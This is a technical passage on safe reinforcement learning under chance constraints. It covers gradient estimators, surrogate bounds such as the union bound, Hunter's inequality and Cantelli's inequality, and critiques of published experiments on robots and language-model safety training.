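The last two rows subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the weight, which leaves the average unchanged because the scores average to zero. Subtracting 1 from G gives the negative of the one-time cost C, so an algorithm that uses the flagged cost gets this reduction in variance automatically. The constant 0.95 is the robot's overall probability of staying safe at q = 0.5. The zero in the last row requires an exact critic, but a real critic has to learn the risk of the short route from observed slips.

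The policies of Chen and colleagues depend only on the current state, so they cannot account for an earlier violation unless the designer adds the flag. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* uses the same likelihood-ratio scores, but its policy can also depend on how much of the cost budget is left. The method also reduces the variance of the gradients and rounds the remaining budget in the cautious direction.

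Both methods record violations over a fixed number of steps, because a sampled episode has to end. Cordiano and colleagues point out that recent policy-gradient methods either assume violations stop after a known time step or use a cautious approximation.

### The primal-dual loop

Chen and colleagues use either estimator in a loop that adjusts the policy and the multiplier together:

1. Run one episode with the current policy.
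2. Estimate the gradient of the expected reward plus λ times the gradient of the probability of staying safe, and move θ a small step in that direction.
3. If an episode is safe, lower λ by ηδ, where η is the step size, but not below zero. If it contains a violation, raise λ by η(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.05, each episode with a violation raises λ by 0.95η, and each safe episode lowers it by 0.05η. The changes cancel on average when 5% of episodes contain a violation.

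Chen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the average violation probability is at most δ and the average reward is at most η(1 − δ)²/2 + ε below the optimum. The proof assumes that δ is less than ½ and that step 2 continues until the policy is within ε of the best one for the current λ. In practice, they take a single gradient step instead. The guarantee covers only the average over all the policies produced during training, so the last one may exceed the limit.

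They also bound how fast the multiplier converges. For the two-route robot, D(λ) is smallest at λ = 60. If λ starts at 0 and the updates use the best step size, the bound guarantees a λ for which the expected value of D(λ) is within 0.1 of its minimum after about 325,000 updates. The bound covers the worst case and the robot may need far fewer, but this problem has only a single decision.

### Learning from a rare signal

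In most reinforcement-learning tasks, the agent receives feedback throughout an episode. The one-time cost is non-zero at most once per episode, and at a strict risk limit it stays zero in almost every episode.

Suppose the violation probability is p = 0.001 and the designer estimates it from n = 1,000 episodes. The standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.001 × 0.999/1,000) ≈ 0.001,

which is about 100% of the value itself. Reducing this to 10% takes about 100,000 episodes.

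The noise goes straight into the multiplier. Let δ be 0.001, and let the designer update λ after each batch of 1,000 episodes:

| Violations in the batch | Effect on λ | Probability if p = 0.001 | Probability if p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | No change | 37% | 27% |
| 2 or more | Rises | 26% | 59% |

If the policy has exactly the permitted risk, λ should not change, but it does in 63% of batches. If the policy has twice the permitted risk, λ should rise, but in 41% of batches it stays the same or falls. A smaller step size averages out more of the noise, but λ then rises more slowly when the policy becomes unsafe.

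A rare violation also needs a large penalty λ. If the short route had a slip probability of 0.001 instead of 0.10, the two routes would tie at λ = 6/0.001 = 6,000 instead of 60. The penalized reward of the short route would then be 10 with probability 0.999 and −5,990 with probability 0.001. Its mean would be 4, as on the long route, but its standard deviation would be about 190. The agent would need about 36,000 short-route episodes to estimate this mean with a standard error of 1, compared with 324 at the original slip probability of 0.10.

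### Dynamic programming and learning compared

Schmid and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches on their simulated delivery robot, which must reach a target safely in at least 60% of runs. They solve the safe-optimal version of the problem, which ignores the cost of failed runs, so the comparison does not directly cover the standard problem. Dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ.

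For the learned policies, they used soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, with small neural networks. The agent receives the reward for success only at the end of a run, which can make learning slow or unstable. They therefore trained in three stages:

1. Set λ high and start the robot at random positions, so that it learns to reach the target from anywhere.
2. Keep λ high but start every run at the true starting position.
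3. Adjust λ until the success probability is about 60%, estimating it from 1,000 simulated runs before each update.

Learning took between 91 and 132 minutes per environment for a complete training run. The time given for dynamic programming is for a single λ. If the search takes 20 steps, as in the earlier vehicle example, dynamic programming takes between 27 and 37 minutes in total.

The learned policies were also worse in three of the four environments:

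| Environment | Cost of successful runs, dynamic programming | Cost of successful runs, learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple-Slit | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 7.04 | 9.31 |

Schmid and colleagues suspect that the learned policy missed the low-cost passage in Simple-Slit because training starts from a very safe policy and gradually accepts more risk. A policy that always goes around the obstacle gains nothing from small changes to its route, so it can keep that route without ever trying the passage.

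Part of the cost difference may arise because the learned policies are safer. The reported averages imply success rates of 63% to 66% for the learned policies, compared with at most 62% for dynamic programming. The dynamic-programming policies are not exactly optimal either, because they use a grid and only 50 sampled actions. This may explain why learning did better in Simple.

This test was mild, since the robot was allowed to fail in 40% of runs. At that rate, 1,000 runs estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of about 4%. At a limit of 0.001, the same number of runs would give an error of about 100%. But the environment had only two dimensions, which favours dynamic programming. With 50 grid cells per dimension, the grid for a six-dimensional robot would have more than 15 billion cells, and learning might be the only practical option.

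### Language models and software agents

For a language model, the designer has to decide whether an episode is a single response or a whole conversation. If it is a single response, and the cost is 1 when the response is harmful and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is already the probability of harm, so no flag is needed. A conversation can contain several harmful responses. If each response independently has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 50 is about 4.9%.

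Much of the work on safe training limits the average cost per response. Safe-RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Safe-RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces Safe-RLHF's adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. Like other expected-cost limits, a limit on the average harm score does not determine what share of responses are harmful.

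*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) limits the probability that its training procedure returns a model whose average cost is too high, which is different from the probability of any violation. The method trains the model under a pessimistic cost limit and then tests whether it meets the real one. A model that passes can still give harmful responses at whatever rate the average permits. The experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B.

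*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) comes closer to the subject, since it fine-tunes language models under a chance constraint.

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. This state contains the whole history, so a classifier that recognises harmful text can compute the violation flag from it. But the paper discounts future costs, which would understate the probability of a violation late in the text.

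For agents that act over many steps, the joint constraint naturally applies to whole episodes. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. It raises a multiplier when the average safety cost of a batch of simulated episodes exceeds a limit. This limit on average cost would be the exact joint constraint if each episode had a cost of 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise.

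SafeDojo scores each episode relative to the others in its group, separately for reward and cost. If the cost were 0 or 1 and rarely 1, most groups would provide no information about safety. For example, if the violation probability is 0.001 and a group has eight episodes, more than 99% of groups contain no violation, so all episodes within such a group get the same cost score.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes a training signal for groups of language-model agents. The signal compares episodes that follow the rules on usefulness. It penalizes episodes that break a rule and excludes them from the comparison. For example, a coding agent that sends proprietary code to an outside tool gets no credit for the better patch it receives in return. As in the safe-optimal problem, a violation cannot improve the objective by lowering the cost or improving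 the result. But the signal applies a fixed penalty to violations and does not limit their probability.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) evaluates agents that use software tools but does not train them. It records a 1 for each episode in which the agent proposes or carries out a forbidden side effect, such as an action it has no permission to take, and a 0 otherwise. The average of these records estimates the probability of any violation, and a designer could use the same indicator as the one-time cost in training. Counting proposals makes the signal less rare, but training under a strict limit would still take many episodes. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 10% takes 100,000 episodes. At ten minutes each, that is almost 700 days of running time, so the designer would have to spread the episodes over many machines.

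## The union-bound surrogate and how cautious it is

An agent that learns from the one-time cost gets very little information about safety when violations are rare. A common substitute charges 1 for every time step outside the safe set and requires

E[N] ≤ δ.

This constraint needs no flag, because the cost depends only on the current state. It is a conservative surrogate. Any policy that satisfies it also satisfies the joint chance constraint, but it rules out some policies that the joint constraint allows. The resulting loss of reward depends largely on how long violations last.

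### The count and the probability

The violation count N is at least 1 in an episode with a violation and 0 in any other episode, so it is never smaller than the indicator of a violation. Taking the expectation of both gives

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = Σₜ Pr(sₜ is outside the safe set).

By the union bound, or Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Cordiano and colleagues describe it as the historical way of handling joint chance constraints, and some recent policy-gradient methods still use it.

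Episodes without a violation contribute nothing to E[N], so

E[N] = Pr(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

The last factor is the mean number of violating steps in episodes with at least one violation. It equals the surrogate's left-hand side divided by the true risk, so we can call it the caution factor.

In the two-route example, every slip lasts five steps and the caution factor is 5. The surrogate constraint is 5 × 0.10q ≤ 0.05, which gives q = 0.1, an expected reward of 4.6 and a true violation probability of 0.01. The exact constraint allows q = 0.5 and an expected reward of 7. Under the surrogate, the robot uses a fifth of the permitted risk and gains a fifth of the extra reward.

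The caution factor also depends on how often the designer samples the state. If the same robot records its position ten times as often, each slip lasts 50 steps. The slips are no more frequent and last no longer in seconds, and the exact constraint still allows q = 0.5, but the surrogate allows only q = 0.01 and a reward of 4.06.

A designer who knows the caution factor can raise the cost limit to compensate. With a limit of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, the two-route surrogate becomes exact. But the caution factor depends on the policy, which changes during training. If the robot found a third route on which slips last one step, a limit of 0.25 would permit a violation probability of 0.25. Raising the limit to mδ is safe only if every violating episode contains at least m violating steps under every policy the agent might learn.

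At the other extreme, the surrogate is exact if the episode ends at the first violation. N is then at most 1, so E[N] and Pr(N ≥ 1) are equal.

### Independent and correlated steps

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the designer divides δ = 0.05 equally among them, so that each step has a violation probability of 0.0005. The expected count is 0.05 however the steps depend on each other, but the true risk varies by a factor of 100:

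| Dependence between steps | Probability of any violation | Caution factor |
|---|---|---|
| No episode has more than one violation | 0.0500 | 1 |
| Independent steps | 0.0488 | 1.025 |
| The same episodes violate at every step | 0.0005 | 100 |

The first and last rows are the Fréchet limits. If pₜ is the violation probability at step t, then

max pₜ ≤ Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ min(1, Σₜ pₜ).

The lower limit holds because a violation at the riskiest step is enough to count as a violation, and the upper limit is the union bound. Each limit is reached under some pattern of dependence between violations at different steps, so a tighter upper bound requires information about that dependence as well as the single-step probabilities.

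For independent steps and a small δ, the union bound overestimates the probability of any violation by only about δ²/2, or roughly 0.001 here. Independence reasonably describes a sensor whose reading is briefly wrong at random moments, but not a robot or a room that tends to stay outside the safe set for many steps after leaving it. Schmid and colleagues say that approximations such as Boole's inequality are known to be conservative, especially over long horizons.

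### Dividing the risk among the steps

Control engineers often use a slightly different form of the union bound. They give each step its own limit γₜ and choose the limits so that they add up to at most δ. Choosing these limits is called risk allocation.

An equal split is simple but can leave much of the allowed risk unused. In the two-route example, it gives each of the ten steps a limit of 0.005. The violation probability at each step from t = 3 to t = 7 is 0.10q, so q can be at most 0.05, for a reward of 4.3. The other five steps are safe and don't need their share. If the designer moves it to steps 3 to 7, the limit at each of those steps becomes 0.01, and q can rise to 0.1.

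No allocation does better than this, because the five probabilities add up to 0.5q and the limits add up to 0.05. In general, a policy satisfies E[N] ≤ δ exactly when it meets the per-step limits of some allocation, because the designer can set each γₜ to the policy's violation probability at step t. An agent trained under E[N] ≤ δ therefore finds the best allocation automatically. This removes the loss from an unsuitable split, but not the loss from counting one slip five times.

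Engineers still allocate risk explicitly because a limit on a single step is easy to turn into a safety margin. Suppose a vehicle's sideways error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 m at every step, and it passes a wall on one side. With δ = 0.05 and 100 equal shares, it must plan to stay 0.99 m from the wall. If the wall is close to the best path at only five steps, the designer can give each of them 0.0098 and divide the remaining 0.001 among the other 95. The margin then falls to 0.70 m at those five steps and rises to about 1.3 m at the others, where the vehicle is in open space and the larger margin doesn't affect its path.

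In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) apply this idea to a planner for vehicles. In one of their scenarios, a small personal aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. It must arrive within 30 minutes and visit a scenic area on the way, with at most a 0.001% probability of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. The shortest path runs close to these hazards, so a small disturbance could push the aircraft into one. Earlier methods fixed every individual risk bound at the same value, which Ono and colleagues say leaves "non-negligible conservatism". Their planner optimises the bounds together with the path.

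Their method assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed noise. It works in three stages of increasing difficulty:

1. If the schedule is fixed and the safe region is convex, risk allocation turns the task into a convex problem, which a standard solver can handle.
2. Obstacles make the region nonconvex. The planner then uses branch and bound, a search that splits the problem into convex pieces and discards those that cannot contain the best plan.
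3. If the arrival times are flexible too, a further branch-and-bound search chooses the schedule.

The flag removes Ono and colleagues' objection that constrained MDPs cannot provide the guarantee they want because these models limit only the expected value of a cost. Their planner does have an advantage over the flagged linear program, because it optimises continuous positions directly and needs no grid.

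*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses this method. It replaces a joint constraint with individual ones whose limits add up to the joint limit, because each individual constraint has an analytical form that an optimiser can use.

### Subtracting the overlaps

The union bound counts an episode once for every violating step. The flag removes this double counting completely by counting only the first exit from the safe set. A planner without the flag can remove part of it if it can calculate the probability that two given steps are both violations.

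Let pₜ,ₜ₊₁ be the probability of a violation at both t and t + 1. A version of Hunter's inequality states that

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ Σₜ pₜ − Σₜ pₜ,ₜ₊₁.

This is because, in a single episode, the number of violating steps minus the number of consecutive violating pairs equals the number of separate visits to the unsafe region. For example, a violation lasting from t = 3 to t = 7 has five violating steps and four such pairs, so it counts as one visit. The right-hand side is therefore the expected number of visits, and every episode with a violation has at least one.

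*Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) compares several bounds of this kind. Kwerel's bound uses only the sum S₁ of the single-step probabilities and the sum S₂ of the probabilities for all pairs of steps. For T steps it equals S₁ − 2S₂/T, which is the tightest upper bound that uses only S₁ and S₂. Hunter's full bound is always at least as tight, because it selects which pairs to subtract. The version with consecutive pairs may be looser than the full bound, but it takes less computation, and a motion planner can include it in its objective because it is a sum over time steps.

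In the two-route example, the upper bounds have the following values at q = 0.5, where the true risk is 0.05:

| Upper bound | Value at q = 0.5 | Largest q for a limit of 0.05 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound | 0.25 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| Kwerel | 0.15 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| Hunter, consecutive pairs | 0.05 | 0.50 | 7.0 |

Hunter's bound is exact here because each slip is one unbroken visit to the zone. If the robot were instead in the zone at every other step, no two violating steps would be consecutive, and the version that uses only consecutive pairs would be no better than the union bound. The full bound could still pair the violating steps and give the exact answer.

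Lower bounds are useful for rejecting plans. If the largest single-step violation probability exceeds δ, the plan breaks the joint constraint however the steps depend on each other.

*Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) applies Hunter's inequality to segments of continuous time. It describes the exact joint risk of neighbouring segments as challenging to calculate, so it subtracts a lower bound on this risk instead. The result is still an upper bound on the total risk, and it gets tighter as the planner samples each segment more finely.

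These bounds are of little use to an agent that learns in a simulator. Penalising each visit requires the agent to remember whether the previous step was a violation. This takes one binary variable, as does the flag, which makes the constraint exact. Penalising visits is mainly useful when the designer wants to discourage repeated violations without penalising longer ones more heavily.

### A bracket around the exact optimum

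Solving the surrogate gives a lower bound on the best reward under the exact constraint. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues adds an upper bound. They write the surrogate as a limit on the average share of safe steps, which must be at least 1 − δ/T in an episode of T steps. Multiplying by T turns this into E[N] ≤ δ. In terms of the violation count, their argument runs as follows:

1. Every policy with E[N] ≤ δ satisfies the joint constraint, so the best reward under the surrogate, R_sur, is at most the exact optimum R*.
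2. An episode with a violation contains at most T of them, so every policy that satisfies the joint constraint has E[N] ≤ Tδ. R* is therefore at most the best reward under this looser limit.
3. Let ν be the Lagrange multiplier of the surrogate, the rate at which the best reward rises with the limit on E[N]. In a constrained MDP this rate never increases as the limit grows, so raising the limit from δ to Tδ adds at most ν(T − 1)δ.

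Together these steps give

R_sur ≤ R* ≤ R_sur + ν(T − 1)δ.

In the two-route example, E[N] = 0.5q and the reward is 4 + 6q, or 4 + 12E[N], so ν = 12. With T = 10 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 4.6 + 12 × 9 × 0.05 = 10, and the theorem gives 4.6 ≤ 7 ≤ 10. The upper bound is uninformative here, because 10 is also the robot's reward when it ignores safety and always takes the short route.

The width comes from step 2, which allows for an episode that is unsafe from start to finish. A designer who knows that no episode can have more than m violations can replace T with m. Here m = 5, and the upper end becomes 4.6 + 12 × 4 × 0.05 = 7, which is the exact optimum.

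The bracket also narrows as δ approaches zero, provided ν does not grow too fast, and at δ = 0 the two problems are the same. Chen and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy, so they expect the surrogate to give up less in tasks where safety is easy to achieve. Their proof assumes that the policy class can represent every random policy based on the current state. For neural networks and other flexible classes, they say the bracket's upper end needs an extra error term that shrinks as the network grows.

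They also use ν(T − 1)δ to bound the duality gap of the exact problem when the policy cannot see a flag. This bound can be very loose too. In the earlier two-stage task with δ = 0.10, an agent without a flag or memory has a duality gap of 0.16, while the bound is 60 × 1 × 0.10 = 6.

### What the experiments of Chen and colleagues compare

The clearest comparison comes from a navigation task in which an agent had 20 steps to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 map with five obstacles. Chen and colleagues trained some policies with a bonus for each safe step and others with a bonus for each wholly safe episode, and varied the size of the bonus. They measured the share of safe episodes and the average reward over 500 episodes. At the same level of safety, the policies trained with the whole-episode bonus generally earned more reward. This comparison doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, because it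 matches policies on the safety they achieved.

They also calculated the upper end of the bracket. It moved closer to the surrogate's reward as the safety requirement rose, but not in a second version of the task, which had 100 steps, one large obstacle and a less suitable kind of policy.

The next test used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently on a pad. Chen and colleagues added the rule that its speed must stay below 0.9 throughout an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 200 episodes:

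| Method | Average share of safe episodes |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on the average share of unsafe steps | 89.0% |
| Joint constraint, whole-episode gradient estimator | 93.3% |
| Joint constraint, estimator with a critic | 95.3% |

The second and third methods earned similar rewards, and the fourth came close to the reward of the unconstrained lander.

These results do not measure how cautious the union bound is. Any policy that satisfies E[N] ≤ 0.05 is safe in at least 95% of episodes, so a policy that is safe in only 89.0% cannot have satisfied it. Chen and colleagues say only that they used a 95% threshold for both kinds of constraint. The baseline probably required 95% of steps to be safe, which is the looser problem from step 2 of their proof. The surrogate would have required 1 − 0.05/1,000, or 99.995%.

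These thresholds are very different. Over 1,000 steps, a 5% limit on unsafe steps allows an average of 50 violations per episode, so a policy could meet it while speeding in every episode. The limit may hardly have restricted the lander, because only 15.7% of episodes were unsafe without any constraint. If all episodes are equally long, the lander would exceed the limit only by speeding for about a third of the time in each of those unsafe episodes.

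Incomplete training could also explain the 89.0%, since the whole-episode estimator missed its 95% target too. In either case, the baseline was less safe than the surrogate would require. A policy that met the true surrogate constraint should be safer than 95% and might get less reward, but this experiment does not measure how much less.

Chen and colleagues also tested two navigation tasks in Safety Gym. They trained each method ten times and evaluated each policy five times. The baselines are DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, and DDPG-Lagrangian, which adds a cost limit and an adjustable multiplier:

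| Method | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 safety (%) | CarGoal1 reward | CarGoal1 safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no constraint | 14.79 ± 5.15 | 80.59 ± 14.00 | 17.65 ± 2.93 | 79.88 ± 39.94 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian, limit on total cost | 5.63 ± 5.90 | 89.39 ± 14.43 | 7.85 ± 7.42 | 89.38 ± 29.81 |
| Joint constraint, estimator with a critic | 6.76 ± 6.08 | 94.30 ± 5.34 | 14.62 ± 2.32 | 99.06 ± 2.02 |

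The joint constraint did better than the cost limit on both reward and safety. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their Theorem 1, but the theorem compares only the rewards of the exact optimum and the surrogate's optimum, so it does not imply that the surrogate will be less safe. The two methods also use different learning algorithms, so the type of constraint may not be the only reason for the difference.

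The spread of the results is another reason for caution. If the ± values are standard deviations, a mean safety of 89.38% with a deviation of 29.81 is close to the largest spread possible for percentages with that mean, so nearly all the individual results must be near 0 or 100. Nine policies with a safety of about 99% and one with 0% would produce these figures. In that case, the apparent advantage of almost ten percentage points in CarGoal1 would come from a single failed training run.

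### A smoothed surrogate on real robots

Mestres and colleagues used the surrogate to train policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. They had intended to constrain the probability of any violation directly, with an indicator for the whole episode, but found that this "tends to stall learning", possibly because the signal is sparse. They didn't report testing the flagged cost, which is just as sparse but arrives at the step where the violation happens.

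The surrogate assigns a cost of 1 − δ/T to each unsafe step and −δ/T to each safe one, where T is the number of steps in an episode. If N steps are unsafe, the costs add up to N − δ, so requiring an expected total of at most zero is the same as requiring E[N] ≤ δ. For the humanoid, δ was 0.1 and T was 500, so one unsafe step cancelled out 4,999 safe ones, or about ten episodes' worth.

They then smoothed the charge for safe steps to

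(δ/T) · (e^(−h(s)) − 1),

where h(s) is never negative in the safe set and gets larger as the robot moves away from danger. A robot deep inside the safe set earns almost the full credit of δ/T, and one at the edge can earn none. The agent thus gets some information about safety even in episodes without a violation. Smoothing never reduces a charge, so the constraint still guarantees the joint one, though it becomes stricter.

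They also discounted the charges, because this worked better in practice. As with the one-time cost, discounting weakens the guarantee. Mestres and colleagues prove that the probability of any violation is then at most δκ, where

κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^(−(T−1))) / T.

Without discounting, κ = 1 and the original guarantee returns. For a fixed horizon, the excess over δ shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. Over long episodes, however, κ can be very large. These are the values for the two-route robot and for the settings in their experiments:

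| Task | Steps | γ | δ | κ | Guaranteed bound δκ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-route robot | 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.68 | 0.084 |
| Humanoid | 500 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 29.9 | 3.0 |
| Drone | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2,293 | 115 |

A probability is never more than 1, so the last two bounds guarantee nothing. The designer can restore the guarantee by dividing δ by κ in the charges, but this would lower the humanoid's limit from 0.10 to about 0.003 and the drone's from 0.05 to about 0.00002.

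The actual risk can be much lower than the bound because the union bound overestimates the probability of any violation. For the two-route robot, the discounted surrogate without smoothing allows q of about 0.109. The true violation probability is then about 0.011, well below both the guaranteed bound of 0.084 and the intended limit of 0.05.

The training method filters updates computed by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each update is a change to the policy that should increase the reward. The method applies the change if it passes a test based on the estimated safety constraint and its gradient, and otherwise applies the nearest change that passes. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with high probability the later ones exceed the constraint by no more than a small margin, which depends on the bias of the estimates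 and the number of sampled episodes.

They trained the humanoid in simulation to squat, crawl and walk. While squatting, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground. While crawling, it had to keep both base and head below 0.2 m. While walking, it had to stay above a minimum height, keep its body's tilt within limits, and keep its centre of pressure within the area under its feet. The main safety measure was the share of episodes with at least one violation, averaged over five training runs.

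In walking, the method produced substantially fewer violations than PPO without a constraint and eventually earned a comparable reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, while unconstrained PPO did not. On the squatting task, it was safer and earned more reward than constrained policy optimization, an established method for expected-cost limits. It was also safer than a version of PPO with an adjustable multiplier, at a very similar reward. Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe states did about as well, but only with a suitable penalty, and Mestres and colleagues found that the suitable penalty depends heavily on the task.

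The drone had to fly between changing targets and stay at least 0.1 m from obstacles, some of which moved towards it. Its violation rate stayed low throughout training, and it earned a similar reward to PPO with safety penalties, which violated the constraints more often. Both robots' policies were then run on real hardware without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles.

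The guarantees do not apply to these results. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer sampled episodes and larger steps than the proofs require, and that they have no tight limits on the bias of their estimates. They also tightened the crawling task's height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training, which their analysis does not directly cover. They describe the proven safety bounds as loose compared with the safety they observed.

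Part of the difference may come from how the code estimates the constraint. It adds up charges over segments of 24 or 32 steps instead of whole episodes, so the discount weight never falls below about 0.73 within a segment, whereas it would fall below 0.01 over a full humanoid episode. The empty bounds of 3.0 and 115 therefore apply to a more heavily discounted constraint than the one used to train the robots, but no theorem in the paper covers the short-segment version.

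## Surrogates from concentration inequalities and tail averages

Some safety rules limit a total instead of a single event. A robot's bumper may survive ten scrapes and fail at the twentieth, and a power line can carry too much current for a minute but not for a day. Let C be the total cost of an episode and d the budget. The designer requires

Pr(C > d) ≤ δ.

This constraint can also be rewritten exactly, but doing so needs a larger state than the violation flag does. Many designers therefore constrain simpler statistics of C, such as its mean, its variance or its average over the worst episodes. Each of these surrogates guarantees the original limit under certain assumptions. In the example below, they allow between 7% and 93% of the average cost that the exact constraint allows.

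### The running total and its price

Suppose that costs are never negative. The designer adds the cost so far, zₜ, to the state, with z₀ = 0 and zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + c(sₜ, aₜ), and defines a new cost that is 1 at step t if zₜ ≤ d and zₜ₊₁ > d, and 0 otherwise. The running total can cross the budget d only once, so the expected sum of the new cost equals the probability that the final total C exceeds d. Limiting that expected sum to δ is therefore equivalent to requiring Pr(C > d) ≤ δ.

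In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) use the same state but replace the constraint with a penalty. With steps numbered 0 to T, an episode that first goes over budget at step t receives a penalty of λ(t + 1) at that step and λ at each later step, so the total is λ(T + 1) regardless of t. They prove that an optimal policy for a given λ is also optimal for some risk limit, which falls to zero as λ grows. But the designer cannot set that limit directly, and the two-route robot example shows that for some limits no λ makes the best policy the only optimal one.

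One reason to leave the running total out of the state is that it can make the state space very large, and a second budget multiplies the size again.

An agent that cannot see its total may lose a lot of reward, however. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, compare agents that see only the state with agents that also see how high their cost so far ranks among its possible values. In their ten-step example, an agent that ignores the limit earns 25 at an expected cost of 25. They then limit the average cost to 15, over all episodes or over the worst ones:

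| Episodes in the average | Best reward, state only | Best reward, state and rank of cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| Worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| Worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

The first agent loses 5.60 when moving from the first limit to the last, while the second loses only 1.07. Most of the first agent's loss comes from what it cannot observe.

### Conditions on the mean and the variance

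Suppose a robot makes 100 turns in a crowded storeroom. Each turn costs 1 if it scrapes the bumper and 0 otherwise. The bumper fails at 20 scrapes, and the designer wants Pr(C ≥ 20) ≤ 0.05. Driving faster saves time but causes more scrapes, so a higher limit on the mean cost lets the robot drive faster. The inequalities below bound Pr(C ≥ d), which is never less than Pr(C > d), so they apply to either definition of a violation.

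Markov's inequality needs only the mean. Every episode with C ≥ d contributes at least d to the average, so E[C] ≥ d · Pr(C ≥ d). The condition

E[C] ≤ δd

therefore guarantees the limit. It is an ordinary expected-cost constraint on the original state. For the robot, it permits an average of one scrape. This seems absurdly strict, but no condition on the mean alone can permit more. If the robot had 20 scrapes in 5% of episodes and none in the rest, its mean would be exactly 1 and its risk exactly 0.05.

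Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation σ of the total. Let μ = E[C] and k = d − μ, with k > 0.

1. For any u ≥ 0, if C is at least k above its mean, then (C − μ + u)² is at least (k + u)².
2. The mean of (C − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so by Markov's inequality the probability of this event is at most (σ² + u²)/(k + u)².
3. The best choice, u = σ²/k, gives Pr(C ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + k²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when

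μ + σ√((1 − δ)/δ) ≤ d.

For δ = 0.05, the mean total must be at least 4.36 standard deviations below the budget. If scrapes occur independently with probability p at each step, σ² = 100p(1 − p) and the mean can be at most about 8.1. Cantelli's inequality does not require independence, but if steps are correlated, σ² must include the covariances between them.

### Exponential bounds

The Chernoff method applies Markov's inequality to e^(sC), which grows quickly when C is large. For every s > 0,

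Pr(C ≥ d) ≤ e^(−sd) · E[e^(sC)].

If the costs at different steps are independent, the expectation on the right is the product of the expectations E[e^(s·cₜ)], so the designer can compute it one step at a time and then choose the best s. For the robot, this raises the permitted mean to about 11.5.

Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler version that uses only the range of each cost. For T independent costs between 0 and 1, it gives the condition

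E[C] + √(T · ln(1/δ)/2) ≤ d.

The robot's margin is 12.2, which leaves a permitted mean of about 7.8. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, derives a margin of the same form for linear constraints with independent, bounded disturbances.

Hoeffding's condition is stricter than Cantelli's here because it allows for the largest variance a cost between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25 per step, while the true variance at p = 0.08 is about 0.07. At small risk limits Cantelli's condition is stricter, since its multiplier grows roughly as 1/√δ and Hoeffding's margin only as √ln(1/δ). With δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's condition permits a mean of up to 1.4 and Cantelli's up to 0.39.

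### The family of convex surrogates

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, put such conditions into one framework. Let Z = C − d be the overrun. They take a generating function ψ that is convex, non-negative and non-decreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for z > 0. For any scale t > 0, ψ(Z/t) is at least 1 whenever the episode reaches the budget, and never negative otherwise. Hence

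Pr(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z/t)],

and the chance constraint holds if some t makes the right-hand side at most δ. The choice ψ(z) = eᶻ gives the Chernoff condition, which they call the Bernstein approximation. An earlier proposal by Pintér fixed the scale in advance, whereas they optimise it together with the decision.

They then look for the smallest ψ, since it gives the tightest bound. A convex function lies above its tangent, so ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, where a is the slope at zero. It is also non-negative, so ψ(z) ≥ max(1 + az, 0). Changing the scale t absorbs the slope a, which leaves

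ψ*(z) = max(1 + z, 0)

as the best choice. Writing τ = d − t, the condition becomes

E[max(C − τ, 0)] ≤ δ(d − τ) for some τ < d.

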